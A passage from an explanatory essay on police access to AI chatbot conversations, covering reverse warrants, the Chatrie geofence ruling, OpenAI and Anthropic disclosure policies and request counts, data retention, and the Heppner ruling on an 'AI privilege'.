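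Reverse warrants also make it harder for users to object before the company hands over their data. Kim, the securities-fraud defendant, could ask a judge to quash the warrant for his ChatGPT records only because he knew about it. Unless someone notifies them, the user police are trying to identify and any innocent people whose accounts match cannot do the same, so only the company can object.

### The legal objections and the police's case

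Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that the Stored Communications Act probably does not authorize reverse searches and that they likely violate the Fourth Amendment. Pfefferkorn reports that Ohm expects these searches to spread to chatbots because chatbots hold so much evidence about their users.

The wording of the act gives Ohm's view some support. It lets the government demand records about "a subscriber to or customer of" a service, which suggests that Congress meant a customer investigators could already single out. But in federal statutes the singular usually includes the plural, and a customer whose name police don't know is still a customer. The statutory argument seems stronger against a search that returns thousands of people than against the one in Maine. If Ohm is right, OpenAI might have had grounds to refuse the Maine warrant, but the defendant could not keep the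 evidence out of his trial on that ground alone.

The constitutional dispute is largely about what police must have probable cause to believe. In Chatrie's case, the government argued that it needed probable cause to think Google had information that would help solve the crime. The trial judge thought police needed grounds to suspect each person whose data they took, which would make a geofence around a busy area nearly always unlawful. The Maine warrant could satisfy either test, because agents had good reason to suspect whoever wrote those messages.

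The Maine warrant might not survive a stricter objection, which is that a company may have to search everyone's accounts to find the one that matches. EFF makes this point about Google, which had to check the accounts of hundreds of millions of users to see who had been near the credit union. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Fourth Amendment prohibits geofence warrants altogether. If the problem is the search of everyone's records, it doesn't matter that the search identifies only one person. That seems too strict for a case like Maine's, where a computer could compare text without anyone reading the conversations that didn't match, though it isn't public how OpenAI ran the search.

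The police's best argument is that some crimes leave no other leads. In Midlothian, they had interviewed witnesses and watched the footage, and the robber was still free. The evidence that Chatrie later tried to suppress may have included his confession and nearly $100,000 in bands signed by the bank teller. Location data can also help police find accomplices and witnesses. The argument is even stronger for forums on Tor, because their administrators try to leave no trace and the harm to children continues while agents look for them. But the justices noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work, and agents in Maine seem to have found their suspect without the reverse search.

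### What *Chatrie* decided

On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that police had conducted a Fourth Amendment search when they got Chatrie's location data from Google, even though the data covered only two hours and a company held it. Justice Kagan wrote that location records are very revealing, that users treat them as their own, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have reached it by treating the data as Chatrie's property.

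A search can still be lawful if police have a valid warrant. The Court left the Fourth Circuit appeals court to decide whether this warrant had enough probable cause and detail at each of its three steps. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because officers chose whom to examine more closely without a judge's review.

Justice Alito, dissenting, thought Chatrie had voluntarily given his location to Google and so had no reasonable expectation of privacy in it. He feared that the Court was moving toward giving suspects a constitutional interest in any sensitive information that companies hold about them, and that police would need a warrant for even the briefest and most harmless request for location data. He would have left more of the regulation of new technology to legislatures.

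If Alito is right about the decision's consequences, it will cover chatbot prompts. Prompts are often more revealing than two hours of someone's movements, and they resemble the emails and documents to which Kagan compared location history, though that comparison was not part of the holding. Kagan also wrote that users do not share their location in the normal sense of "wanting a third party to see or use it." A person who types a prompt does want the company's system to use it. The government could use that difference to argue that the ruling doesn't cover prompts, although someone who asks a maps app for directions also wants the company's system to use their location. Paul, Weiss expects litigants to contest whether the ruling extends to other reverse requests. Pfefferkorn predicted before the decision that whoever lost would look for ways to distinguish AI records, as many lower courts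 had read *Carpenter* narrowly.

The Supreme Court's ruling that agents need a warrant would have changed nothing in a case like Hoehner's, because HSI had one. OpenAI and the lower courts still need to know when a reverse warrant is valid, which the Court left open. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concluded that it is still unclear whether anyone can draft a valid geofence warrant.

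A defendant who persuades a court that a reverse warrant was invalid may still not get the evidence excluded. Under the good-faith exception, prosecutors can generally use what police found if officers reasonably relied on a warrant that a judge had approved. The UNC School of Government expects Chatrie himself to lose because of this exception. The first people police identify through their prompts could well lose for the same reason, which makes it more important for the company to raise any objection before it runs the search.

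## Should AI companies comply? Policies, request numbers and arguments

A company that receives a valid search warrant must obey it or ask a judge to quash it, or risk being held in contempt. US law also requires AI companies to preserve records when investigators ask, and to report child sexual abuse material they know about. But companies can still decide how closely to scrutinize a demand, whether to challenge it, whether to help in an emergency, how long to keep conversations and, unless a court forbids it, whether to warn the user. They make promises about these choices in their published policies, which they can change.

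### What the companies promise

OpenAI's policy, effective January 1, 2026, requires US authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to get content data, while a subpoena or court order is enough for non-content data (OpenAI, 2026). Officers must specify the kinds of records they want and the period the records cover, and OpenAI says it provides nothing more. The warrant rule has no exception for old or opened messages, so it protects users better than some readings of the Stored Communications Act would.

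OpenAI also promises to tell users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional, such as when a warning could put someone in danger. If a court has ordered it not to tell the user, it does so once the order expires. In an emergency, an officer must explain why there is no time to get legal process and how the data would avert the danger. OpenAI then decides case by case.

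OpenAI's most relevant rule for reverse warrants is that a demand must "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue." OpenAI already had this rule when Pfefferkorn wrote about the Maine warrant in October 2025. Yet it answered that warrant, which gave a prompt and two responses instead of a name or email address. OpenAI therefore seems to accept a piece of text as identification, at least when only one account is likely to contain it.

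Pfefferkorn thinks giving police a list of everyone who entered a certain prompt would break the rule. That is the natural reading, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that "account(s)" allows several matches. If a judge orders the search, the company would need a legal objection, such as that the warrant is too broad, because its own policy is not a defense. The rule is most useful before a judge's order, as a reason to send a demand back and ask police to narrow it.

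Anthropic makes a stronger commitment than OpenAI to challenge improper demands, but its position on warrants is vaguer. In its reports on government requests, Anthropic says it challenges or rejects demands that are overly broad, vague or legally deficient. OpenAI's policy lists what a demand must contain but doesn't promise to fight a bad one. Anthropic also notifies users, with similar exceptions, and encourages agencies to ask the customer for the data directly. That may work for a business customer, but police can hardly ask a suspect without alerting him. Anthropic says only that under US law a search warrant "may request a user's content," without promising to insist on one. EFF has said the company could be more precise.

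xAI's wording is looser still. Pfefferkorn quotes its policy as requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant," which leaves open whether a subpoena would ever be enough for a conversation. The FBI used a warrant in the Grok stalking case, and investigators who relied on a subpoena for content would risk losing the evidence under *Warshak*. The wording would matter much more if courts decided that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover chatbots, because users would then depend more heavily on what the company had promised.

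### How often governments ask

OpenAI received 37 government demands in the first half of 2024 and, according to its *Trust & transparency* page, 794 in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so the latest figure is only about one demand per million users. The table omits January to June 2025.

| Period | Non-content requests | Led to disclosure | Content requests | Led to disclosure | Emergency requests | Led to disclosure |
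|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–June 2024 | 29 | 18 (62%) | 8 | 6 (75%) | 0 | 0 |
| July–Dec 2024 | 57 | 43 (75%) | 13 | 10 (77%) | 1 | 1 |
| July–Dec 2025 | 224 | 146 (65%) | 75 | 62 (83%) | 10 | 1 (10%) |
| Jan–June 2026 | 620 | Not given | 146 | Not given | 28 | Not given |

The share of content requests that led to disclosure was slightly higher in late 2025 than a year earlier, but OpenAI received only 13 such requests in the earlier period, so the difference means little. OpenAI does not explain why some requests produced no data, so the figures can't show how often it resists. It may have objected to some, but it may also have found no matching account, or police may have withdrawn the demand.

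In late 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of ten emergency requests. Perhaps it rejected the others because officers had time to get a warrant, but ten requests are too few to be confident of that. OpenAI received 28 in the following half-year, so the disclosure figure for that period would be more informative.

Judging by its late-2025 report, OpenAI probably did not give police hundreds of people's conversations in answer to one broad prompt search. It disclosed content from 84 accounts in response to 62 requests. If each response covered at least one account that no other response did, the largest could have covered at most 23 accounts (84 minus one for each of the other 61 responses). However, police could have asked only for the names of matching users, which OpenAI would count as a non-content request. It disclosed non-content data from 307 accounts in response to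 146 requests, so by the same calculation, a single response could have covered as many as 162 accounts.

Anthropic receives far fewer demands. It reported one non-content request in late 2024, for which it provided no data, and no requests at all in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two requests for content and provided data for both. It also received 20 requests for non-content data and provided data for seven. Another seven requests asked it to preserve data from 29 accounts, compared with eight accounts in the content requests. Police ask for preservation while they obtain legal process, so more warrants were probably coming. Anthropic's transparency page, as updated on July 23, 2026, had child-safety figures for the first half of that year but no newer report on government demands.

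Neither company says what crimes police were investigating, how many demands came with gag orders, how many it challenged in court, or whether any started from a prompt. Companies can publish more detail than this. Automattic, which runs the blogging service WordPress.com, broke down the 119 government requests for information it received in the first half of 2024 by country and type of legal process. EFF wants AI companies to count bulk demands separately. This would be the most valuable addition, because one reverse warrant can affect more people than a hundred ordinary ones, and the current reports would count it as a single request.

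National security demands, some of which can be for content, are even harder to assess because the US government lets companies publish the numbers only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for late 2025, in addition to 309 ordinary requests, so its total could be anywhere from 309 to 558. Anthropic reports 0 to 99 for 2024, after a one-year delay.

Counts of government requests also leave out most of what reaches the police. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI filed 126,597 reports with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, about 159 for every government request it received. OpenAI says these reports can include user information and the illegal material itself, and that the center forwards them to law enforcement. The reports cover fewer users than that, because OpenAI can file several about one person. OpenAI must report child abuse material once it knows of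 it.

OpenAI does have a choice about reporting threats of violence, as it did with Zhou. It has not said how often it reports them, according to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026). *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examined 27 public documents from six US AI companies. None of the companies disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to report a user, or whether it would tell the user afterward.

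### When to comply and when to object

The case for complying with every valid warrant is strong. A judge has already found probable cause, and nobody elected or appointed a chatbot company to decide which investigations should get evidence. Delay can also hurt people, especially when the suspect is still at large.

But a warrant's validity is often disputed. Judges usually hear only from the police before they sign one. Many judges approved geofence warrants for years, and *Chatrie* left open whether those warrants were valid. In a reverse search, usually only the company can object beforehand, so if it complies automatically, no judge hears the other side in time.

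Pfefferkorn wants AI companies to comply with properly drawn warrants and fight overbroad ones. She thinks fighting them is in the companies' own interest, because geofence warrants multiplied once Google started answering them. She asks whether OpenAI would move to quash a demand for data when a gag order keeps the user from learning of it. She also asks whether chief executive Sam Altman's close ties to the Trump administration influence how OpenAI responds to federal demands. She offers no evidence that they do, and outsiders can't check because the published figures don't separate federal demands from state ones.

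A company that moves to quash a warrant is asking a judge to decide after hearing both sides, and it still has to comply if it loses. The objection that a company has no business protecting protesters or abortion patients from laws it dislikes would be a good one against a company that ignored warrants, but not against one that challenges them in court.

A more serious problem is that companies may fight only when it is popular. Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude jumped when Anthropic resisted the Department of Defense, partly over mass surveillance of Americans, and she hopes users will reward that kind of resistance again. They might, but they might also punish a company for contesting an equally bad warrant in a child abuse case, and courts often make the rules for everyone in cases with unsympathetic defendants. Companies should therefore commit in advance to the kinds of warrant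 they will contest, whatever the crime. EFF asks them to promise to fight bulk orders in court, notify users before complying and publish regular counts. OpenAI and Anthropic already promise notice in most cases and publish counts, but OpenAI's policy contains no promise to go to court.

### Keeping less data

A company can't hand over conversations it no longer has. EFF wants AI companies to minimize the data police can reach, and gives examples of prompts people would not want on file, such as "how to escape an abusive relationship." Deleting data protects users even if the company's lawyers are timid, its policy changes or a judge signs a bad warrant. It also protects them from hackers and civil litigants.

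However, deletion protects guilty users as well as innocent ones. If OpenAI had kept nothing, agents in Maine could not have used the suspect's prompts to look for him, and in other victims' cases chat records may be the best lead. Deletion can also hurt a defendant, who may need the rest of his chats to show what he meant if an affidavit against him quotes three damaging prompts.

It's hard to say how much this would hinder police and prosecutors. Chat records seem not to have been essential in the best-known cases. Livelsberger left notes, the Maine agents apparently identified their suspect through military recruiters, and the first Palisades jury leaned heavily toward acquittal despite the chats. But prosecutors may rely on chats more in cases that end in guilty pleas and get little publicity.

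Chatbot companies could adopt a compromise like Google's change to location history and store conversations only on users' own devices. Police who had a suspect could still get a warrant for his phone, but nobody could search every user's chats for a particular sentence. The company's servers would still have to process each prompt to answer it, but they would not have to keep it. Companies would lose the stored chats they use to improve their models, and they might find it harder to notice someone like Zhou, who repeated his threats over time.

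Existing lawsuits limit how soon a company can start deleting chats. OpenAI had to preserve chat logs for the copyright cases against it, and in July 2026 news organizations asked a federal judge to sanction it for allegedly deleting some, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. A company is in a much better position if it adopts a short retention period before anyone sues or investigators ask it to preserve an account.

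### *Heppner* and the proposal for an AI privilege

Altman suggested a more ambitious protection, an "AI privilege," in June 2025, writing that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor." The next month he said on a podcast that conversations with AI should have the same privacy as those with a therapist, as SOFX's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Used in Lawsuits, OpenAI CEO Warns* (2025) reported. A privilege lets someone keep a confidential communication out of evidence even if it is relevant. Unlike a stricter disclosure policy or a shorter retention period, it could protect conversations that police find on a suspect's own laptop.

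In *Heppner*, the defendant, Bradley Heppner, had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of a fraud investigation when he used Claude to prepare reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents then searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his conversations with Claude. His lawyers said that he had given Claude information he had learned from them, and that he had made the reports for his discussions with them.

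Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, rejected the claim of attorney-client privilege mainly because Claude is not an attorney, which he thought settled the matter. The judge also found that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic had told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's responses, trained on them and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators. He thought it was less clear whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice, but noted that Claude says it can't provide any. Rakoff added that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent.

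Heppner also relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it did not apply because his lawyers had not asked for the reports and the reports did not reflect the lawyers' strategy when Heppner wrote them.

Roth and Wexler argue in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis* (2026) that Rakoff misread existing law. Attorney-client privilege already covers some conversations with non-lawyers, if the client needs those people to get legal help. Interpreters are the classic example, and the leading case, *United States v. Kovel* (1961), treats an interpreter brought by the client the same as one provided by the lawyer. On this view, it should not matter that Heppner turned to Claude on his own initiative. He would have to show that he needed it to communicate with his lawyers, and many clients could not show this, though some could.

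They also point out that the federal rules protect documents a party prepares for his own case. Rakoff answered that the criminal rule limits what a defendant must hand over in pretrial discovery, whereas the FBI had seized these documents under a warrant. That may be a fair reading of the rule, but it oddly lets prosecutors get a defendant's notes about his defense by searching his home when they could not have demanded them in discovery.

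The confidentiality finding is also open to question. A criticism published in Lawfare compares chatbots to cloud storage, where a law firm can keep documents without losing privilege if the vendor takes reasonable steps to protect them. The comparison fits a business service that promises confidentiality better than a consumer chatbot whose maker reserves the right to train on what users type. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that Rakoff left open whether a non-public AI tool or a different privacy policy would change the result.

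Other judges don't have to follow *Heppner*. The foundation contrasts it with a Michigan federal court ruling on a self-represented litigant's use of ChatGPT. Gil (2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that a Texas court protected a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute. But both were civil cases, and none of the three rulings creates the general privilege Altman wants.

Robbins makes the main case against a privilege for chatbot conversations in *Against an AI Privilege*, an essay that Rakoff cited. Courts recognize privileges to protect relationships with people such as lawyers and therapists, who have enforceable duties of confidentiality and can lose their licenses. Chatbots have no such duties or licenses. People also use the same chatbot for legal questions, recipes and homework, so courts would have to sort through huge numbers of conversations to decide which qualified.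 Litigants could run embarrassing documents through a chatbot to hide them, and companies could use the privilege to avoid scrutiny of their products. Robbins doubts that people need a privilege to be candid, since they already tell chatbots so much without one.

The last argument is weaker than the others, because many users may not know that police can read their chats, and may say less as more cases reach the news. But a general privilege would exclude some strong evidence. Ryan Schaefer's question about whether anyone could know it was him is the sort of thing a client might ask a lawyer. Even Roth and Wexler, who want courts to protect more conversations, think a suspect's questions about how to conceal a shooting should remain available to prosecutors. It seems better to apply the existing privilege to people preparing to talk to a lawyer than to protect everything anyone says to a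 chatbot.

Robbins wants legislatures to limit how long companies keep sensitive conversations and how they use them, with a judge supervising access in emergencies and serious cases. Companies could do some of this themselves by promising users more confidentiality in their terms, which might also help users who claim privilege in court. But in August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had agreed to terms saying her prompts "may be disclosed to third parties," according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Rakoff relied on much the same language in Anthropic's policy to find that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality.
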